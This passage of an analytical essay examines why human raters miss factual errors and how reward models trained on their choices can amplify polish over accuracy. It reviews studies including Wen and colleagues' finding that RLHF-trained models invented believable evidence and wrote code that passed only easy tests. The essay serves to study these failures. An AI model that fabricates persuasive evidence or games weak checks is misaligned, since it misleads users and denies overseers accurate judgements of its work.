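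Combining the workers' answers hides some of the errors that individuals caught. Four workers checked each output, and an error counted fully only if most of them marked it, or half if they split evenly. Suppose each worker independently notices 30% of the outputs with factual errors and raises no false alarms. The combined answers would then include only about 22% of those outputs, so a true rate of 20.3% would appear as 4.4%, close to the actual result. Individual workers may therefore have done somewhat better than the table suggests, though they would still have missed most of the errors.

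Unreliable marks also make the weights from the first experiment harder to interpret. Suppose a false statement lowers an output's score by one point, 20% of outputs contain one, and workers mark an error in 4% of outputs but are wrong about half of those. Then 50% of marked outputs and about 19% of unmarked outputs contain a false statement, so the two groups' average scores differ by only 0.3 points. The low weight for factual errors may partly reflect poor marking. Refusals are easier to recognise, and workers agreed about them much more (0.94, compared with 0.64 for factual errors, on a measure that corrects for chance agreement).

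Hosking and colleagues also told the models to write some outputs confidently and others cautiously. Workers found factual errors in 2.2% of the confident outputs and 7.1% of the cautious ones, whereas the researchers found them in 24.6% and 12.5%.

### False answers against short and ungrammatical ones

Researchers can avoid unreliable marks by planting the errors themselves. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Some versions were correct, some contained false statements, and others imitated a learner of English who made spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind was written at about 100 words and at about 50. When GPT-4 hadn't made the intended mistakes, they edited the answers by hand.

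Many of the major errors were absurd. One answer on coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", which combines yoga and flute-playing. The grammar mistakes were just as obvious, as in "get with plenty sleep".

Judges saw two versions side by side and chose the better one or called it a tie. The 377 crowd workers, hired on Mechanical Turk, had each completed over 5,000 tasks with a success rate of at least 99%. The 20 experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so their expertise was in education and language more than in fact-checking. Two language models, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1, also acted as judges. The crowd workers and the models judged all 5,280 comparisons, and the experts judged a sample of 200.

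Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. The gap between the ratings of A and B predicts how often A will win, counting a tie as half a win:

expected share of wins for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

Applying this formula to the published ratings gives the expected share of wins for the correct 100-word answer against other versions:

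| Opponent | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% | 60% | 58% |
| About three minor factual errors | 58% | 69% | 83% | 69% |
| About three major factual errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| Spelling mistakes | 57% | 53% | 82% | 75% |
| Grammar mistakes | 61% | 58% | 98% | 92% |
| Correct, but half as long | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |

The crowd penalised major falsehoods about as much as bad grammar and less than brevity. Random clicking would pull all of the crowd's figures towards 50%, but it wouldn't make raters penalise brevity more than falsehoods. The experts penalised major errors most. Each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so small differences, such as 53% against 54%, mean little.

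Wu and Aji conclude that judges rate answers with factual errors more favourably than short or ungrammatical ones, but this was not true of every group. By the same formula, the crowd would choose an answer with major errors over a correct short one 58% of the time, and over an ungrammatical one 51% of the time, practically a tie. For the experts, the figures are 31% and 22%. GPT-4 and Claude-1 rated the answer with major errors above the ungrammatical one but not above the correct short one.

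### Asking about accuracy separately

An overall choice doesn't show whether the crowd failed to notice the errors or cared more about length. Wu and Aji therefore repeated the comparisons with separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. Even when asked about accuracy, the crowd gave almost the same rating to correct short answers (963) and short answers with major errors (955). The experts rated the two about 250 points apart, and GPT-4 rated them 412 points apart.

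The crowd's ratings also hardly varied on the other two criteria, so many workers may have been rushing. The website made them wait at least 20 seconds before submitting, but to read two 100-word answers in that time, they would have to read 600 words a minute. The experts averaged about two minutes per comparison.

GPT-4 also failed to judge the criteria fully independently when asked about each one separately. It rated the language of correct 100-word answers at 1415 and that of answers with major factual errors at 995, although Wu and Aji had planted no language mistakes in either version. Their definition of language included clarity and coherence, so an absurd answer might deserve a slightly lower rating, but probably not one that low. GPT-4 received each question in a separate query, so an earlier answer about accuracy could not have influenced its language rating.

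*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* found a similar problem when language models rated business models. Adding a sentence saying that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed the business changed the ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points.

People with research training can merge criteria too. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academic researchers from the study's own team rated four chatbots' answers to 23 questions over three rounds, and two other members analysed their ratings and comments. The evaluators tended to reward long answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or the links didn't work. They also confused correctness with depth, marking down correct answers for being too brief.

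One question was a request for help planning a train journey to a meeting. One evaluator gave an answer the lowest score for relevance because it contained no timetable. Another noticed the same omission but gave the answer a middling score, and the third gave it the highest score without comment. Three evaluators are too few to show how common these scoring habits are among researchers, let alone crowd workers.

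### Whether raters missed the errors or didn't mind them

The low weight of factual errors in overall scores may reflect what users want. Someone who asks how to make sloe gin gets no help from a refusal, but can still follow a recipe that gives the wrong date for the drink's invention. Hosking and colleagues' workers marked only whether an output contained a factual error, so a trivial mistake counted as much as a dangerous one. Another group of workers scored outputs by how happy they would be with them, so the scores may accurately describe those workers' preferences.

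Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, found some support for this explanation. They showed 71 Mechanical Turk workers pairs of ChatGPT answers about events too recent for the model to know, and told them in the instructions that one answer admitted this and the other gave false information. The workers still preferred the false answer 70% of the time. Another 80 workers, who after choosing had to judge whether a sentence in their chosen answer was true, preferred the false answer 68% of the time. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, also found that people disliked models admitting their limits, which may help explain the large weight for refusals.

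The workers' choices in the *Fool Me, Fool Me* experiments contradicted their stated preferences. Those who had to judge a sentence rated the importance of giving only accurate information at 4.8 out of 5, and the importance of giving information even if it was wrong at 1.25. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare this to people who say they prefer healthy food and then choose junk food. Some workers may have chosen without much thought, since they earned 50 cents for five pairs and took about three minutes. The paper's breakdown of the first group by gender shows the opposite result, with 70% choosing the honest answer, but this is probably a labelling mistake, because the second group's breakdown matches its main result.

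Workers seemed to care more about accuracy when they had to check it. In another pair of experiments, Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues offered workers a choice between a plain answer and one that underlined true sentences and crossed out false ones. Workers preferred the plain version 60% of the time, but only 51% of the time when they also had to say whether a sentence was true. Many found the plain version neater, so choosing it doesn't mean they were indifferent to the truth.

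Other results are hard to explain by preference alone. Hosking and colleagues' workers missed most of the factual errors even though their task was to find them. Wu and Aji's crowd workers rated true and false short answers as almost equally accurate. If they had noticed the errors but not minded them, their accuracy ratings should have been much further apart.

Real users also miss errors. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations in which users chose between chatbot answers. Only 12 of the responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error, such as a slightly wrong figure or an invented book title by a real author. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. An expert on Italian comics, though, kept testing the chatbot until it made something up. Most conversations were about recommendations, feelings or general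 questions, so accuracy may often have had little effect on which answer people preferred.

The workers who marked errors in Hosking and colleagues' study also gave each output an overall score. In almost every case, their scores were more strongly related to the marked errors than the other group's scores were. Looking for errors may have made workers take them more seriously. But the same workers gave both the marks and the scores, so someone who disliked an output could have marked more errors and given it a lower score. In a cleaner test, workers would score an output, see its errors and then have the chance to change the score. If they had already noticed the errors but not minded them, few scores would fall.

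## Models trained on quick human judgements

When developers train a model on raters' choices, a false statement that raters missed has the same effect as one they noticed but didn't mind. If raters prefer the answer with the error, training makes the model more likely to write similar answers.

### From choices to scores

A reward model is usually a language model altered to output a score for an answer instead of text. Developers often fit the scores to human choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which Miroyan and colleagues also used for the Search Arena votes. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the formula gives the probability that a person prefers A as 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

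Suppose two answers describe Lake Baikal. Answer A is polished but gives the wrong depth, and answer B is clumsy but correct. If 30% of raters notice the error and choose B, the other 70% choose A. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. The best fit gives A a 70% chance of winning, which requires a gap of

r_A − r_B = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

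The gap would be the same if every rater had known the depth and 70% had preferred the better prose anyway.

One pair of answers has little effect on a reward model. But if raters choose a polished answer with a false statement in thousands of pairs, and the false statement is different each time, the chosen answers have little in common except their polish. The reward model will then probably give high scores to polished answers on subjects not covered in its training data.

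Asking more people about each pair can make this worse. If nine raters choose independently and each has a 70% chance of preferring A, the chance that a majority prefers A is the sum, for *k* from 5 to 9, of

C(9, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(9 − *k*)

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* raters out of nine. The total is about 0.90. A developer who trains on the majority's choice therefore gets a gap of about 2.2 instead of 0.85, and the three raters in ten who noticed the error have even less influence. (If 70% had noticed it, the same vote would have picked the correct answer 90% of the time.) Pooled error marks are different, because one rater's mark is enough to flag an error for checking.

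### Training a model to raise its score

Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed too far, this can produce strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty when the model moves away from its original behaviour:

reward = *r* − β × ln(*p*_new / *p*_old)

*r* is the reward model's score, *p*_new and *p*_old are the probabilities that the trained and original models would write the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give the best possible solution to this trade-off. The trained model should write each answer with a probability proportional to

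*p*_old × e^(*r*/β)

If the original model was equally likely to write either Baikal answer, the odds that the trained model will write the polished one rather than the other are 7 to 3 when β is 1, the same as the split among the raters. The odds rise to more than 5 to 1 when β is 0.5 and to about 4,800 to 1 when β is 0.1. Training can therefore turn a moderate preference among raters into near certainty. These ratios are only illustrative, because real training stops short of the best solution and researchers may rescale the scores.

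An accident during Ziegler and colleagues' work shows how closely a model can follow its reward. They wanted cheerful continuations of passages from books and had instructed raters to reject sexually explicit text. A programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward, but the training still favored natural-sounding text. The researchers were asleep during the run, and by the end the model continued even innocent passages with sexually explicit text.

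### Summaries that copied the article

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Freelancers working through the data-labelling company Scale AI read each text and chose the best of four summaries. After training on 60,000 of these choices, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news, though it learned to skip openings such as "hi" and "hello".

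The freelancers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news. But they preferred a copy of the text's first three sentences to the model's summaries in 55% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 60% for news.

Copying may be the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers told raters to reject summaries with information that wasn't in the text, but didn't mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate. Another version of the model, first trained on human-written summaries, copied much less, but only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate.

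Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters also used copying as a shortcut, since raters could quickly see that a sentence came straight from the article. The agreement rates fit this suspicion. On Reddit summaries, raters agreed with one another 46% of the time but with the researchers only 38% of the time, while two researchers agreed 61% of the time. The raters may have shared a standard that the researchers didn't, but the 38% figure has a margin of error of five points, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

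If raters did use this shortcut, it made the summaries more truthful but less like summaries. Whether training on quick judgements favours polish over accuracy depends on which shortcut the raters take.

The researchers doubted that collecting more choices and averaging them would solve the problem. Each summary had different faults, so even careful raters had to decide which fault mattered most. They suggested asking raters to describe what was wrong with a summary or to correct it, because two people can accept each other's criticisms even if they disagree about which matters most.

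### Raters with training and regular feedback

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, continued this work with newer, larger models and much closer supervision of the raters. They recruited people through Upwork and two labelling companies and paid them by the hour, so rushing earned nothing extra. New raters practised on comparisons that the researchers had already judged, and sometimes immediately saw the researchers' choice and the reasons for it. Only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on.

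Before comparing two summaries, raters wrote down what they understood from each without seeing the original post. This revealed ambiguities that someone who had just read the post might miss. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the raters who performed worst.

Random choices would agree 25% of the time in the 2019 study, where raters chose the best of four summaries, and 50% of the time in the 2020 study, where they chose the better of two. To make the studies comparable, the table also gives agreement adjusted for chance, calculated as (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance).

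| Who agreed about Reddit summaries | 2019 | 2019, adjusted | 2020 | 2020, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters with researchers | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Raters with one another | 46% | 0.28 | 72% | 0.44 |
| Researchers with one another | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |

The raters' agreement with researchers tripled between the two studies. The task probably hadn't become much easier, because researchers agreed with one another about equally well in both. The 77% figure comes from summaries by a single model. Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73% for the training data as a whole, which is still 0.46 after the adjustment.

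When three raters judged the same pair, their majority choice matched the researchers' 77% of the time, compared with 72% for individual raters. If all pairs were equally hard and the raters erred independently, the majority would have matched about 81% of the time. The shortfall may mean that raters shared some mistakes, or that some pairs were so close that even the researchers disagreed. Stiennon and colleagues still usually collected only one judgement per pair so that they could cover more pairs.

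Like the 2019 raters, the trained raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the published summary, and the researchers mostly agreed when they checked these cases themselves. That preference is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. The shortcut explanation is more convincing for Reddit posts, where the 2019 raters preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary 97% of the time, but the trained raters gave low scores to summaries that simply copied.

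Raters preferred the largest trained model's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, or 65% after the researchers adjusted for length. They also rated its summaries as more accurate than those of a model trained only to imitate human summaries. The reward model could also detect some errors of content. When the researchers swapped the roles of people in a summary, it scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

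However, the reward model exaggerated the raters' preference for length. The researchers had people make small improvements to summaries. When an improvement made a summary shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of training a model harder to raise its predicted score. Light training against an earlier reward model improved the summaries, but with more training people liked them less even as the predicted scores kept rising. Eventually, people generally preferred the summaries with lower scores. Careful raters don't prevent this, because the reward model is trained on a limited range of summaries and can score unusual ones wrongly.

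The raters worked for thousands of hours to provide this supervision, even though the posts they read were short and the summaries had fewer than 48 tokens. Checking a long report would take each rater much longer.

### Convincing people in three minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program to solve a problem.

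For the story questions, the researchers trained one model on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers, and another on judgements of answers to the same kind of question. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs by running a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

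Then 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the story answers. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs and could run their own tests. Both groups judged answers to 250 questions or problems per task, without knowing whether the model had produced an answer before or after training. They earned more for correct judgements. They had up to three minutes for a story answer and ten for a program.

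The last column gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
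| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their answers more often. After the second kind of training, people judged the story answers less accurately than chance. They put in no less effort than before. They used the full three minutes both before and after the models' training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

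The trained story model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. In one case it made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The original model also invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical, and the model sometimes started an argument defending one answer and ended it defending the other.

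The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on running tests. One of its programs passed 26.8% of the full set of tests for its problem, compared with 58.3% for the original model's attempt. But the program passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the original model's attempt typically failed the first one.

Evaluators had three minutes for stories that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, and nobody could read one properly in that time. Even before the model's training, they were wrong about two times in five. The results therefore apply to hurried judgements, and people with an hour per story might not have been persuaded by the invented evidence.

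### Stories cut short

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found two serious problems. During training, the software cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models' input left out the story entirely, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right.

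A model in this position can learn to argue better, but it can't improve its answers by reading more carefully. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, the model chose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both the model and the reward model the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell, so the missing text caused much of the problem, but not all of it.

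The critics repeated only one of the three experiments, and not the human study. Their model became more accurate, but nobody knows whether its remaining wrong answers also became more convincing. In the programming task, the software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which might have encouraged dense code. The critics did not rerun that task to check. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

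Wen's team replied in the critics' own post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* The team argued that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check a long document either.

The second argument has some merit, since many raters have had no source to check. But it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that produced the answers. The experiment mainly shows what can happen when neither the model nor the reward model has the facts. It gives little idea of how large the effect is in ordinary training.

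### Rewards for separate errors

A single preference doesn't show which sentence was at fault. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, instead had crowd workers check answers to factual questions against source passages and mark three kinds of error: irrelevant or repetitive parts, incorrect or unverifiable facts, and missing information. They trained a separate reward model for each kind.

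In this method, the factual reward model gives each sentence +1 if it detects no error and −1 if it detects one, and the researchers multiply these scores by 0.5. If the model detected the wrong depth in the first sentence of the Baikal paragraph, that sentence would get −0.5 and the other three could still get +0.5 each.

The same workers also compared whole answers to the same questions. Both tasks took about six minutes and paid $1.65 per question, so Wu and colleagues could train one model on each kind of judgement at similar cost. Both models started from one that had learned from 1,000 human-written answers. The percentages below are the shares of sentences with no factual errors and of shorter segments with no irrelevance or repetition.

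| Training | No factual error | No irrelevance or repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.9% | 51.3% |
| Whole-answer preferences | 78.1% | 48.2% |
| Separate errors | 81.6% | 51.3% |

These figures come from the researchers' own reward models, which favours the method that trained on those models. But people who checked 200 answers also found the fewest factual errors in that method's answers.

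Training on whole-answer preferences also reduced factual errors. The workers who gave these preferences had the passages and were asked to base their choices on all the errors they could find, so the result is consistent with the studies in which raters overlooked such errors. Training on preferences can make a model more accurate if the raters have checked the facts.

When workers compared the two trained models' answers for overall quality, they preferred the model trained on separate errors 30.5% of the time and the other model 24.5% of the time. The rest were ties. On 200 answers, that difference could easily be due to chance. A developer who looked only at overall quality might have seen no advantage in the more accurate model.

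The preference reward model also predicted its raters' choices poorly, getting 57.2% of comparisons right when guessing would get 50%. The factual model got 77.8% of sentences right. Workers may have weighed faults so differently that their overall choices had no consistent pattern to learn.

The separate rewards trade off against one another, so someone still has to decide how much each kind of error should count. Without the factual reward, the share of sentences without factual errors fell to 64.0%, below the starting model's 73.5% on the same questions, while relevance rose. The model had begun answering without consulting the passages. Giving more weight to relevance also made answers shorter and less accurate.

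If workers who mark individual errors overlook a false sentence, the reward model learns from an example in which that sentence counts as correct. Wu and colleagues' workers had short passages that contained the answers, but Scarecrow's workers couldn't look anything up and seldom spotted wrong facts.

### Critiques written by models

Raters might find more errors if a model pointed some out. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries of one aspect of a text. One story described a king and revealed in its last line that he was a character in the video game *Minecraft*. A model's summary of the setting mentioned only a medieval kingdom, and the example critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

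Raters who saw such critiques found about 50% more flaws. People also wrote deliberately misleading summaries for the study, each with a known flaw, and raters who saw critiques found that flaw 50% more often. The second result is more convincing, because someone who sees a list of suggested flaws will naturally report more flaws, including trivial ones.

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to criticise. But Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that larger models were closing the gap between recognising a bad answer and explaining what was wrong with it. A model may therefore recognise a bad answer without giving the rater anything to check.

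OpenAI later trained models to critique computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, report that people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the code contained errors that a model had made naturally. The models also caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. The bug count is better evidence than the preference figure, because the developers had trained the models on human feedback, and some of their advantage in preference might come from writing critiques that people like.

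The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". Most of the tasks in this data did not involve code, although the critics had trained on code. The raters had missed these errors, as one would expect from the studies of crowd workers.

Critic models sometimes report bugs that don't exist, which could lead a rater to reject a correct answer. McAleese and colleagues found that people working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. People may find it harder to reject a critic's false reports about prose, since STORYSUMM's workers accepted some of GPT-4's mistaken suggestions even though they had only a short story to check.

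### Rewards that software can check

If software can determine whether an answer is right, developers can base the reward on correctness instead of a rater's judgement. Wen and colleagues tried this as a check on their own method, rewarding only correct answers. The model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

A partial check can fail in much the same way as a hurried rater. The reward in Wen and colleagues' programming task was also automatic, but it was based on only the two easiest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. The model learned to pass simple tests without getting better at solving the problems.

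Software can check a basketball score against a table, but most open-ended text, such as an essay or a piece of advice, can go wrong in ways that no set of tests fully covers. Expert raters can recognise some of these errors if they have time. Wen and colleagues' evaluators included editors and experienced programmers, but they still accepted many wrong answers within a few minutes.

Developers can also write a rubric, a list of specific points for judging each answer. This replaces one broad question with several narrow ones, which raters in most of the earlier studies answered more reliably. But whoever writes the rubric has to anticipate the errors an answer might contain. A rubric for the Baikal paragraph might give credit for mentioning the ferry, the best season and the winter crossing. The paragraph would get credit for all three, and the wrong depth would not lower its score.
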